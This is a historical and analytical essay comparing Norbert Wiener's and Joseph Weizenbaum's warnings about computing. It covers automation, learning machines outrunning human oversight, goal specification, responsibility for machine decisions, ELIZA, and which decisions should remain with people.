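# Joseph Weizenbaum and Norbert Wiener compared as early warners about computing

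## Norbert Wiener's warnings from 1950 to 1960

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) and Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) were professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who worked on computing and warned the public about it. Both feared that people would hand decisions to computers and then lose control of the results. Wiener wrote first, when computers were still rare. Weizenbaum, who quoted Wiener, published his main warnings in the 1970s.

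Wiener was a mathematician who earned his doctorate at Harvard at nineteen and joined MIT in 1919. During the Second World War he worked on predicting the paths of aircraft so that anti-aircraft guns could hit them, and after the war he refused further military work. His warnings about machines appear mainly in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), a book for general readers, and "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (1960), an article in the journal *Science*.

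Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, left Nazi Germany with his family in 1936. In the 1950s he worked at General Electric on a computer system that processed bank checks. He became known for ELIZA (1966), a program that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. He came to MIT in 1963 and Wiener died in 1964, so they overlapped there for little more than a year at most. Steve Heims, who introduced the 1989 reprint of Wiener's book, counts Weizenbaum among the writers who carried on Wiener's work, but neither he nor biographical sketches of the two men mention a meeting between them.

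### Cybernetics, feedback and learning machines

Wiener coined the word *cybernetics*, from the Greek for steersman, for the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and used it as the title of a technical book published in 1948. He treated control and communication together because someone who gives an order has effective control only if a message comes back showing that the other party has understood and obeyed it. Wiener held that this was as true of machines as of people.

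The message that comes back is feedback. A person or machine uses this information about the results of one action to correct the next. Wiener's example is an elevator. If a mechanism opens the outer door because the elevator ought to have arrived, a passenger may one day step into an empty shaft. A safe mechanism opens the door only when the elevator is there. Corrections can also be too strong. A gun that is pushed too hard when it lags behind its target swings past it, has to come back, and may keep swinging more and more widely.

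In both examples the designer has fixed the rule of correction in advance. Wiener also described a higher kind of feedback, which he called learning, in which a machine uses its past results to change the rule itself. Anti-aircraft guns of the early 1950s aimed using fixed statistics about how pilots fly. Wiener imagined a gun that would track the target plane, detect patterns in its flight and rewrite its own aiming rules, though he knew of nobody who had built one.

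### *The Human Use of Human Beings*

The title of *The Human Use of Human Beings* refers first to organizations and then to computers. In the 1950 edition, Wiener criticized organizations in which all orders come from above and none return, and he called the book a protest against "this inhuman use of human beings". Without feedback, the leaders of such an organization may base a policy on a complete misconception of facts that their subordinates know perfectly well.

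Wiener backed this with biology. An ant hatches with its behavior almost complete, because its body has no room for a large memory and its metamorphosis destroys most of what it might have learned. A human being may spend forty percent of a normal life learning. Wiener therefore thought that fixing people in permanent functions, as fascists wished to do, degraded them and wasted the ability to learn, which makes the species strong. He saw the same wish in businessmen who surround themselves with yes-men, and in laboratory heads who give each subordinate one problem and begrudge any thought beyond it.

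Wiener expected computers to compete with people for work in a second industrial revolution. The first had replaced human and animal muscle, and the second would replace "judgments of a low level", in offices as well as on assembly lines. In the automatic factory he described, a central computer would take readings from instruments such as thermometers and photoelectric cells, send commands to motors and valves, and check the results. The largest computers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but he thought a model good enough to run a factory would cost a few thousand once manufacturers made it in quantity. He expected this change to affect wholesale grocers and car manufacturers, but not corner groceries and garages.

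Wiener expected the new tools to take ten to twenty years to become established, or less than five if there was another great war. He argued that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of slave labor, so anyone who competes with it must accept the conditions of slave labor. He predicted that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". He had already raised the issue with the head of the American auto workers' union in his *Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949). Time's *Come the Revolution* reported that people had often dismissed him as an alarmist on this subject.

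Those who disagreed with Wiener about unemployment were closer to the truth than he was. The US unemployment rate stayed below 10 percent throughout the 1950s and 1960s, compared with roughly 25 percent in 1933. Wiener did not withdraw the warning, and in his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural".

The book also warns about government. In December 1948 the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* printed a review of *Cybernetics* by a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, which Wiener quotes at length. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect data on matters such as production and the market, estimate how people on average would react, and work out the most favorable decision. The State would then be the best-informed player in every game, and could beat any other player by offering a choice between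 immediate ruin and planned cooperation. Dubarle thought the machine was some way off, because in politics the players' reactions keep changing the rules. He thought the game could become stable enough to compute if either a skilled player exploited the ignorance of the masses or the masses willingly left their decisions to a privileged few.

Wiener replied that the machine itself was no threat because it was "far too crude and imperfect" to gain control over humanity on its own. He wrote that the danger to society came from "what man makes of" the machine. A person or a group might use such machines to control everyone else, or political leaders might govern by methods as narrow as if a machine had devised them. He believed that this was already happening on both sides of the Cold War, where groups of officials were making policy with game theory, the mathematics of strategy that John von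 Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had developed.

In this book, Wiener placed the danger more in the users than in the machine because the machines of the time were crude, a weakness that he wrote "saves us so far". Other texts from the same years show that the machine's own behavior already worried him. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes his essay "The Machine Age", drafted in 1949, in which he predicted that machines would do what people ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". A text that Schultz (1999) reposted describes a 1954 talk to physicians in which Wiener cautioned against letting machines become masters.

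Heims, who compared the two editions, found the 1950 version blunter and more political. The declaration against the inhuman use of people comes from that edition, as does most of a closing attack on American anti-communism. The 1954 version is organized around the physics of probability, and Heims regretted the loss of the earlier edition's pungency. He lists no change to the discussion of Dubarle, and the forecast for automatic factories appears unchanged, judging by a press report on the first edition that Afflictor reprints. In 1954 Wiener added that two meetings with business managers had left him less "thoroughly pessimistic" than before.

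### The argument of the 1960 article

By the end of the decade a learning machine existed, and Wiener's attention shifted from the people who might misuse machines to how the machines themselves operated. He gave the lecture behind the *Science* article in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and the journal published it on 6 May 1960. Wiener argues that machines can, and already do, go beyond some of their designers' limitations, which can make them dangerous as well as effective. He rejects the view that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

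Wiener concedes that people can perhaps, in principle, come to understand the behavior of any machine they build. But that understanding may take far longer than the machine takes to act, and criticism that comes after the machine has finished its task is too late to prevent harm, just as a driver who notices a wall too late can't avoid hitting it.

His evidence is a checkers program from International Business Machines (IBM). Wiener does not name its author, Arthur Samuel, whom a photograph in Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) shows playing against it in 1959. The simplest game-playing machine scores each possible move by a fixed formula. In its linear form this is

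score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each f measures some feature of the position, such as pieces gained or the mobility of the pieces, and each w is a weight that says how much the feature counts. The machine plays the move with the highest score. Because the weights never change, a trick that beats it once will beat it again. A learning machine stops from time to time, goes through the record of past games, and looks for the weights that best separate games won from games lost. Then it plays on with the new weights.

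Wiener reported that a program that learned checkers became markedly better than its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that learning machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". That is a strong conclusion to draw from checkers, since the programmer could still switch the computer off. The program does show that a designer can write every line of the learning procedure and still fail to foresee how it will play. Wiener also noted that the program was clumsy in the endgame because it used one strategy throughout, and that chess programs had reached only a fair amateur level. Some of his friends expected master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make a prediction. The program Belle earned a master rating in 1983.

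Wiener turned from checkers to nuclear war, and thought learning machines would probably one day program the pushing of the button. A machine would have to learn this from war games, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that achieves "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything else, including national survival. This could happen without the machine malfunctioning or rebelling, because people gave it the wrong task. AI researchers now use the term "goal specification" for giving a machine an objective that matches what people want.

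Wiener then compared the machine to a slave. He wrote that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel, because an owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help and also wholly obedient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He reasoned that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master. This comparison is the weakest step in the article, because the Greek slave had wishes of his own that could conflict with his master's, and the checkers program has nothing like them. It does support the more modest point that people who depend on an adviser cleverer than themselves have trouble checking the advice.

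The next comparison, a medical one, is better. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand, because the brain receives no information about the body's position. This lack of information is as disabling as paralysis. Similarly, an operator can have a working off switch but not know when to use it, if the machine handles its data faster than the operator can follow.

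### The bottle factory

Wiener described two failures in one sentence about a bottle factory. If the factory is programmed for maximum productivity, its owner may go bankrupt on a stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The first failure is the wrong objective, since the owner presumably wants a profit. The second is that the correction comes too late.

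A hypothetical example shows the difference between the two. Suppose that a bottle costs 10 cents to make and sells for 12 cents, that customers buy 1 million a month, and that the owner has $180,000 in reserve. A machine told to make as many bottles as possible makes 1.5 million in a month. Production costs $150,000, sales bring in $120,000, and the owner loses $30,000.

The machine can lose money even with a sensible objective, such as making only as many bottles as will sell. Suppose it makes 1 million bottles a month, and when demand drops to 500,000 it keeps working from old sales figures. Costs are $100,000 and sales bring in $60,000, so the owner loses $40,000 a month.

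| Objective (all figures invented) | Delay before anyone sees the sales figures | Loss per month | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make as many bottles as possible | 6 months | $30,000 | Bankrupt after 6 months |
| Make as many bottles as possible | 1 month | $30,000 | Survives with $150,000 |
| Make what will sell, but demand halves | 6 months | $40,000 | Bankrupt in the fifth month |
| Make what will sell, but demand halves | 1 month | $40,000 | Survives with $140,000 |

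The total loss is the monthly loss multiplied by the delay. If the figures arrive promptly, the owner can correct even a wrong objective, because he can see the unsold bottles piling up and change the order. Late figures lead to losses even when the objective is good, because the market has moved and the machine is still using old data. When the objective is wrong, a faster machine makes the problem worse, since it produces more unsold bottles each month and leaves the owner less time to react.

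The same distinction applies to Wiener's fairy tales. The sorcerer's apprentice wants water but cannot find the spell to stop the broom before the house floods. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in the machinery at work. The wish itself leaves out what the father cares about most, and no correction is possible.

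The best-known sentence of the article joins the two failures. Wiener writes that if people use a machine that acts so fast and so irrevocably that they cannot step in before it has finished, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A badly chosen purpose is an ordinary mistake when people can intervene in time, but it becomes a disaster when they cannot.

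Wiener closed by applying the same idea to science, where the speeds are reversed. A scientist's working life is short compared with the development of science, so a scientist sees little of where the work leads. Wiener concluded that using new powers faster is not always better, and that scientists have to imagine the consequences in advance.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel, whose program had supplied the evidence, replied in *Science* in September 1960 with a short article that added "A Refutation" to Wiener's title. He argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he wrote, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer supplied. He allowed that programs might one day revise their own rules, or that one machine might design a better one, but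 said each would still need instructions on how to proceed. He thought no machine could cross the gap between carrying out human wishes, however elaborately, and having a will of its own.

Samuel held to this view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and wrote of problems that people ought "in all justice" to delegate to machines. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised an earlier, milder paper of Wiener's as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article.

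Arthur Samuel's refutation succeeds against part of what Wiener wrote. Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves, and his references to the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would come to dominate mankind, suggest a machine with aims of its own, and he did not explain how a machine would acquire them. The rest of his argument does not depend on machines having their own aims. The bottle factory has no will, and the war-gaming machine pursues exactly the victory that its programmers defined. Samuel's premise that every intention in a machine comes from its programmer explains why these examples go wrong, because the machine will carry out a goal even if the programmer stated it carelessly.

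The premise also does not address the problem of timing. "Nothing comes out that has not been put in" can mean that a machine's behavior follows from its program and its data. Wiener had more or less granted this when he allowed that people might understand any machine sooner or later. It can also mean that the people who wrote the program know what it will do, or can find out in time to stop it. Only the second reading would be reassuring, and Samuel's own program counts against it, because he had put in a procedure for adjusting weights but not the play that beat him.

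The two readings differ more when applied to the learning systems of 2025 and 2026. The developers of a large language model choose its architecture, its training data and the measure of success, and an automatic procedure then sets billions of numerical weights. The model's output still follows from those weights, its input and some random sampling, so Samuel remains right that no magic is involved. He also said that a machine could do nothing until it had instructions on how to proceed. Developers today write instructions for learning, but they never write down a method for most of what the model can do. They find out what it can do, and what it tends to aim at, by testing it after training, and users later discover abilities and faults that the tests missed. Wiener had based his warning on a checkers program whose author could have printed out and read its short list of weights.

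## Responsibility for what machines do, from Wiener to Weizenbaum's 1972 article

Wiener thought that a person who hands a decision to a machine must answer for the result, even if the machine's maker could not foresee it. A machine that cannot learn follows its instructions literally, so he wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that people must examine its rules, and find them acceptable, before they let it decide anything about their conduct. That precaution is weaker with a machine that learns, because it may make decisions that its owners would not have made or would not accept. Wiener warned that anyone who throws his responsibility on the machine, "whether it can learn or not", casts that responsibility to the winds and will find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind".

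The owner of a learning machine is responsible for its decisions even though he cannot know them in advance, because he knew this when he chose to rely on it. Wiener applied the same rule to bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations, which he called "machines of flesh and blood" when they use people as cogs. An official who lets a department decide for him is no less responsible than one who lets a computer do it.

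### Machines as a way to avoid blame

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener considered why people might want to give such decisions to machines. He described the "gadget worshiper", an engineer or organizer who is impatient with human unreliability, picks meek subordinates, and admires machines for their speed and accuracy. Wiener suspected that such a person also wants to escape personal responsibility for a dangerous decision. A machine suits this purpose because its user cannot fully understand it but can presume that it is objective.

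Wiener listed older ways of avoiding responsibility for a decision. Castaways draw lots to decide whom to eat first. Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps, defended himself by saying he had obeyed orders. A firing squad is given some blank cartridges so that each man can believe he did not kill the prisoner. Wiener expected the official who pushes the button in the next atomic war to ease his conscience the same way.

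The firing squad is the closest of these examples to a computer, because someone has arranged the ignorance beforehand and the men benefit from it. Wiener admitted that a wish to avoid blame was hard to establish in any particular case, and he named nobody who had hidden behind a computer. Weizenbaum described how an organization could reach the same state even if nobody in it had set out to avoid blame.

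### The 1965 symposium and ELIZA

Weizenbaum gave an early version of that account in 1965, at a symposium on computing held by the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US military. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, told the meeting that he refused to work on problems he considered ill-conceived. Weizenbaum answered by distinguishing problems that are wrong to work on from problems that aren't worth the time. Doctors need a license because they deal with dangerous things. He thought computer specialists dealt with dangerous things too and needed a professional standard to appeal to when they said "I will not do this", but he saw no sign of one. He said that atomic scientists had felt after 1945 that they had known sin, and that computer people might feel the same by 1984 or so.

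Weizenbaum's main example was a program that helps a company decide whom to hire by turning an applicant's scores on psychological tests into a profile. At first the personnel officer knows how the program weighs the scores, and he uses the profile alongside an interview. A year or so later both he and the programmer have left. The new officer doesn't know where the numbers come from, but finds that relying on them is the easiest way to justify his decisions to management. Weizenbaum called the result "the inhuman use of human beings", Wiener's phrase from 1950.

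The following year he published his description of ELIZA. The program searched each sentence a user typed for keywords listed in a script. When it found one, it cut the sentence into pieces by a fixed rule and turned them into a reply, changing words such as "my" to "your". When it found none, it used a stock phrase or went back to something the user had said earlier.

Weizenbaum had expected the illusion to fade once people learned how the program worked. His secretary knew that it understood nothing she typed, yet when he walked in on her using it, she reacted as if he had interrupted a private conversation. Some psychiatrists took the program seriously, although he regarded it as a parody of a therapist. According to *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), an article in MIT's student newspaper, these reactions moved him to write his 1976 book, *Computer Power and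 Human Reason*. The evidence is anecdotal, and a person who confides in a program will not necessarily take orders from it. But the reactions gave him reason to doubt that explaining a program is enough to stop people from trusting it too much.

### Systems without authors

Weizenbaum began *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), published in *Science* on 12 May, by mocking the usual essay on the subject, which lists the benefits of computers, mentions unemployment and privacy, and ends by asking for more money for computer research. He thought computers had changed society much less than the press claimed, and that their important effects would be indirect. The microscope, for example, led to the germ theory of disease, which helped to weaken the authority of the Church, and nobody in the seventeenth century could have predicted that.

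Weizenbaum wrote that some programs rest on a theory. Dendral contained more chemistry than many chemists with doctorates knew, and Mathlab more applied mathematics than many mathematicians. Unless Mathlab has a bug, a user who doubts one of its answers is disputing the mathematics. Governments and armed forces, however, relied on "enormous patchworks of programming techniques" that programmers had strung together until they worked. His examples were the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the war games in the Pentagon. Teams built these over many years, and by the time they came into use, most of the original programmers had left or moved on to other work. After that, no individual or small team could understand them. Weizenbaum later called such systems incomprehensible programs.

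Weizenbaum concluded that decisions now followed rules that nobody knew explicitly, and that nobody could change these rules because any substantial alteration was likely to stop the system from working. He gave the example of the operating systems of certain large computers, which everyone disliked but which could not be changed because too many people depended on them. Such systems could still grow, so each generation might pass them to the next with the old assumptions still built in.

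Weizenbaum's claim about change goes too far. In the late 1990s, programmers around the world fixed the dates in old business software long after its authors had left. The work was slow and very expensive, which supports a weaker version of his claim.

Weizenbaum's best-known claim concerns the people who use these systems. He thought that a bomber pilot does not feel responsible for the children he burns because he never sees them. Policy makers who used computer games were worse off than the pilot, in his view, because they believed they were still making policy when they had given that up to a technology they did not understand. He wrote that responsibility had "altogether evaporated", since no human being any longer answered for "what the machine says". His father used to end arguments with the words "it is written". Weizenbaum could at least read that text, imagine its author and disagree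 with the author's values, but he could not do the same with the Pentagon's systems because they had no author to imagine.

Wiener said that responsibility comes back to the person who threw it away, which seems to contradict Weizenbaum's statement that it has disappeared. Taken literally, Weizenbaum's statement is wrong, because an official who orders an air raid on the advice of a system he does not understand has still ordered it. Weizenbaum did not hold to the literal meaning either, since he accused the policy makers of abdicating and later in the article told computer scientists that they were responsible for the consequences of their work. But nobody is left who can explain the system's advice. Without such a person, nobody can challenge it, and an inquiry would find only a long list of people who each did a small part. Weizenbaum's passage helps to explain why in practice nobody answers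 for such a decision, whereas Wiener's is about who ought to.

The article's evidence is thin. Weizenbaum described no case of an official following a recommendation that nobody could explain. The one accident he dated was on 11 September 1971, when a programming error destroyed 117 weather balloons that a satellite was monitoring. The accident shows how much damage an error can do, but someone evidently understood the system well enough to find the cause. The hypothetical hiring program of 1965 illustrates his argument better than anything in the 1972 article.

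### What Weizenbaum took from Wiener

Weizenbaum wrote that Wiener had foretold the loss of understanding in a "remarkably prescient article" from 1960, and he quoted lines from its opening page. The table follows the order of Wiener's text.

| What Wiener wrote in 1960 | Did Weizenbaum quote it? |
|---|---|
| Machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, which makes them effective and dangerous | No |
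| People may come to understand any machine, but perhaps not for years or generations | Yes |
| Machines are faster and more precise than people, so they can outdo people at a task without being more intelligent | No |
| Understanding may come long after the machine has finished | Yes |
| Human criticism may then come too late to matter | Yes |
| Understanding should therefore keep pace with the machine's performance | No |
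| Machines that learn escape the complete control of their makers | No |
| People must be sure that the machine's purpose is the one they want | No |

The quotation starts one sentence after Wiener states his thesis and omits his lines on speed. Weizenbaum had to add "machines" in brackets because the noun was in the part he cut.

These cuts change the cause of the problem. In Wiener's article, people fall behind because the machine works fast and revises its own policy. This can happen even to a program's sole author while he is still working on it, as it did to Arthur Samuel with his checkers program. In Weizenbaum's article, people fall behind because many programmers added pieces over the years and then left, and the resulting program would be just as hard to understand if it ran slowly.

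The two causes call for different remedies. Wiener wrote in 1964 that he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over. A handle helps someone who can see that the car is heading for a tree, but it would not have helped a general with a war game whose result looked reasonable and whose rules nobody knew. He would have needed documentation, or a program built on a theory he could check.

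Weizenbaum had some basis for his reading. Wiener's remark that understanding might take generations fits a patchwork at least as well as a fast machine. A later passage, which Weizenbaum did not quote, supports his reading even better. In it, Wiener says that with automatic programming, the people who design and run a machine no longer properly understand many of the steps that lead to its results.

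The omission of purpose matters more. A program that everyone understood could still ruin the owner of Wiener's bottle factory if he gave it the wrong goal, while a Pentagon system with a sensible goal might still have been beyond anyone's understanding. Weizenbaum did raise the question of ends in 1972 by asking people whether they needed such systems at all, but he did not discuss how to specify a machine's goals.

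### Autonomy and the public's view of machines

Weizenbaum and Wiener meant different things when they wrote about autonomous machines. Weizenbaum defined an autonomous machine as one that runs for long periods on an internal model of some part of the world, without inputs from sensors or a human driver. A clock is autonomous in this sense because it works from a model of the planetary system. The computer was his supreme example because it could hold models of almost unlimited complexity. Wiener was concerned with machines that, unlike clocks, might escape their makers' effective control.

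Wiener's examples show how the definitions differ. His unsafe elevator door runs on an internal model, so it is autonomous by Weizenbaum's definition. His self-correcting gun is not autonomous by that definition, because it takes constant readings from the world, although it is much closer to what worried Wiener in 1960.

Weizenbaum wrote that people valued computers for this kind of autonomy, and he did not treat it as a danger in itself. He found it strange that people admired autonomy in machines while serious thinkers denied it to human beings. He had in mind the Harvard psychologist B. F. Skinner, who had just published *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971). He also attacked the computer scientist Herbert Simon, who had written that a man, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple, and that most of his apparent complexity comes from his surroundings. Weizenbaum objected that this leaves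 no room for a person with deeply held values of his own, and asked, "How does one insult a machine?" Wiener was much less troubled by comparisons between people and machines. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he argued that machines could learn and even reproduce, and he compared the offense people took at this with the earlier offense at Darwin.

Wiener and Weizenbaum also saw opposite errors in the public's view of machines. Wiener complained in 1960 that the public underrated them. Weizenbaum blamed most of the potential harm from computers on properties that people wrongly attributed to them. He wrote that the layman had little information beyond the computer community's propaganda, which the press amplified. He therefore told computer scientists to be modest in their claims and to make the limits of their systems "brilliantly clear".

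One person can make both errors. A manager may underrate a program's capacity to surprise its programmers by assuming it can do only what they intended, and overrate its judgment by assuming its answer must be objective. Both assumptions give him a reason not to check the answer. Wiener noticed the second error too, since his gadget worshiper relies on the machine's presumed objectivity. Weizenbaum had watched people confide in ELIZA, so he had better evidence that people overrate machines than Wiener offered that they underrate them.

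### What each man asked of scientists

A research scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a paper he had written for the government during the war. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply in January 1947. In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) argued that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that supplying scientific information is not always innocent. He wrote that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they were least inclined to trust with it. In his view, guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect anyone at home. He did not expect to publish any future work that "irresponsible militarists" could use to do damage.

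Wiener conceded that his refusal was only *pro forma*, since the paper belonged to a government organization and the company could get it with enough effort. He was still glad that the paper was hard to find, because this gave him the chance to raise the issue, and he made the letter public so that other scientists could reach their own decisions. In *Pure Science*, an article in the Trotskyist newspaper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honorable but of limited use, and thought that critics with lower moral standards than Wiener's had argued more consistently.

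Weizenbaum rejected the reasoning behind that objection. He asked whether speech recognition would be used mainly to spy on private conversations, and whether anyone but governments and very large corporations could use giant computer systems. Those who answered that such things were inevitable, he wrote, either believed that society had already lost control of its technology or held the "thoroughly immoral position" that "if I don't do it, someone else will". He called the belief in inevitability self-fulfilling. If every specialist who could build a system assumes that the others will, they all have a reason to take part, and the system gets built.

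This is a good reply when few people have the necessary skill and a refusal may persuade others. It is weaker when many others could do the work, as they could for the company that wanted Wiener's paper. The reason to refuse is then that a person is unwilling to take part, and both men thought that was enough. Weizenbaum wrote that the fundamental question was "what shall I be?", and that he could answer it only for himself.

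Wiener was less consistent about the argument from inevitability. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, written in the year of the letter, he argued that scientists could not suppress the new techniques and that trying to would leave them to the most irresponsible engineers (Wiener, 1948, *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*). This is close to the position Weizenbaum condemned, but Wiener used it to defend publishing the science, and he wanted to keep his own work in fields remote from war, such as physiology. He placed his hopes in a public that understood what was coming, though he called the hope that the good would outweigh the concentration of power "a very slight" one.

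Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017) recounts how Wiener turned down all grants from the Department of Defense and so stayed on the sidelines while cybernetics became established in the United States at two laboratories with military funding, one of them at MIT. He kept his professorship, but a programmer who refused an employer's order could not count on keeping a job. At the RAND symposium, Weizenbaum had wanted a professional standard to support such a programmer. In 1972 he wrote that the individual computer scientist "can and must decide", and he did not mention the standard again.

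## Which decisions should stay with people, in Weizenbaum's 1976 book and in Wiener

In 1972 Weizenbaum told computer scientists to decide for themselves what work to refuse. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he tried to say what they should refuse, and why. He argued that some decisions should stay with people even if computers become very good at making them. Wiener had taken up the same question in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) and also divided the work between people and computers, but he expected the division to change.

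### Judgment and calculation

A calculation applies rules to data, and anyone who applies the rules correctly gets the same result. Weizenbaum thought that judgment also involves deciding what matters, which people do based on their values and their experience of living among others. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, traces this contrast partly to the political theorist Hannah Arendt. Weizenbaum quoted her on American policy makers who prided themselves on being rational and who "did not judge; they calculated".

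One of Weizenbaum's opponents, John McCarthy of Stanford, a founder of artificial intelligence research, believed that people could tell a computer everything a judge knows. Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and remarked that they could flip coins too. He concluded that the limits on using computers can be stated "only in terms of oughts" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*).

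Weizenbaum believed that people had lost sight of such limits because they relied on instrumental reason, a term he took from the philosopher Max Horkheimer. It means reasoning about how to reach an end without examining the end itself. University of St Andrews lecture slides titled *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarize one of his examples. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. They offered the military another means without questioning its end. The example does not depend on computers, but people who argue this way have little ground for refusing a computer that reaches the same end more cheaply.

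### An alien intelligence

The argument about computers themselves has four steps:

1. There is no limit in principle to how intelligent a computer could become.
2. A computer acquires its knowledge from its own experience of the world, which must differ from a human being's.
3. Its intelligence will therefore always be alien to human intelligence in some human affairs.
4. People ought not to give it decisions in those affairs, even if it would decide correctly.

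For the first step, Weizenbaum wrote that he could see "no way to put a bound on" a computer's intelligence, which often surprises readers who expect a skeptic. The second and third steps rest on his idea that the problems a creature faces largely define what it is. In *Book-review complaint*, a letter defending the book, Greenberger (1977) quotes Weizenbaum's claim that people face problems "no machine could possibly be made to face".

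The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had helped to start the chemistry program Dendral, found only one of the book's arguments for a limit on machines persuasive. In *Weizenbaum book*, a review he sent to the *New York Times*, Lederberg (1976) agreed with Weizenbaum that compassion and judgment draw on a lifetime of being human. He dismissed the rest of Weizenbaum's case against machine creativity as repeated statements of personal faith.

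The fourth step does not follow from the third. A doctor who has never been pregnant can deliver babies well, and few judges have been to prison, so lacking an experience does not by itself disqualify someone from making decisions about it. Weizenbaum therefore needs the further premise that in some matters, how a decision is reached is important as well as whether it is correct. This is plausible for a prisoner asking for mercy, who may reasonably want an answer from someone able to imagine being locked up, but not for a patient who wants to know whether his wrist is broken.

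### Psychotherapy

ELIZA had made automated psychotherapy a practical question. In 1966 three psychiatrists, quoted in an article on EMHIC Global's website, wrote that a computer system could handle "several hundred patients an hour". They wrote that the system would not replace the human therapist, who would help design and operate it. But at 300 patients an hour, a therapist supervising the system would have 12 seconds for each. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a network of therapy terminals in cities, according to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*.

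McCarthy, who reviewed the book in 1976, saw no objection to computer therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976) replied on 16 April, in *A Response to John McCarthy*, that a prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what the patient and the surgeon lose by it. Surgeons need some psychological distance to cut into living flesh, but he thought many of them end up seeing everyone, including themselves, as objects. He argued that a surgeon should therefore keep some sense of the patient as a whole person. He thought it even more important that nobody push patients into seeing themselves as objects, and he feared that computer therapy would always do this. He could not call the result a cure in any reasonable sense.

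This makes the argument hard to test. If a program relieved a patient's depression, Weizenbaum could still say that it had damaged the patient's idea of what a person is. He gave no evidence of such damage, and what he had seen with ELIZA suggests otherwise. His secretary treated the program like a person, and nothing he reported suggests that she came to see herself as a machine. The comparison with a good human therapist also leaves out people who cannot get one.

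Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who had also worked on Dendral, questioned the moral premise of Weizenbaum's argument, that treating someone as less than a whole person always dehumanizes him. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) replied that people sometimes want anonymous treatment, as when they vote. Weizenbaum partly conceded this in his remarks about surgeons, where he accepted that many situations call for a clinical attitude. His objection is stronger for therapy than for voting or surgery, because a patient may need the therapist to attend to them as a person, which a program can only imitate.

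### Temporary and permanent limits

Weizenbaum set two limits on computers in the same passage of the book. The first is permanent. He wrote that a computer may reach correct decisions in court or in psychiatry, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". A few lines later he wrote that "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise", and concluded that we ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. The repeated "now" implies that this second limit would end if someone found a way to make computers wise.

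The temporary limit depends on what computers can do, and it is much weaker now. AI systems in 2026 can do original mathematics, and many people use them for therapy, companionship and advice about their lives. There is no agreed test for wisdom, so it would be rash to say that developers have built wise systems. But it is no longer safe to assume that a computer's advice on a delicate matter will be foolish. Researchers have to test the advice for each kind of task, and where it proves sound, this limit is no longer a reason to keep the task from computers.

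The permanent limit holds up better because Weizenbaum did not base it on the weakness of computers. A large language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, so it has much more to draw on than a computer had in 1976. It can describe grief in detail, but it has not lost a parent and will not grow old, so the difference in experience that Weizenbaum described remains however well the model performs.

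Weizenbaum's argument holds for a narrower set of decisions than he claimed, those in which the person affected has a claim to be dealt with by another human being, such as a criminal sentence. Because that claim is moral, tests of a computer's ability can neither establish nor refute it. A person can also give it up. Someone who knowingly prefers to talk to a program has not been wronged in the way that a defendant would be if the state replaced his judge with one without asking him. Weizenbaum would have objected to both, since he thought that computer therapy would harm human culture as well as the patient.

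### Wiener's division of tasks

Wiener's rule in *God and Golem, Inc.* was to "render unto man the things which are man's" and to give the computer the rest. This rule is not much help without a way to decide which things are man's, and Wiener decided by comparing abilities. A computer could do in a day what would take a team of human calculators a year, with few blunders. The brain was better at handling vague ideas. People could write poems and novels out of material that any computer of the day would have had to reject as formless.

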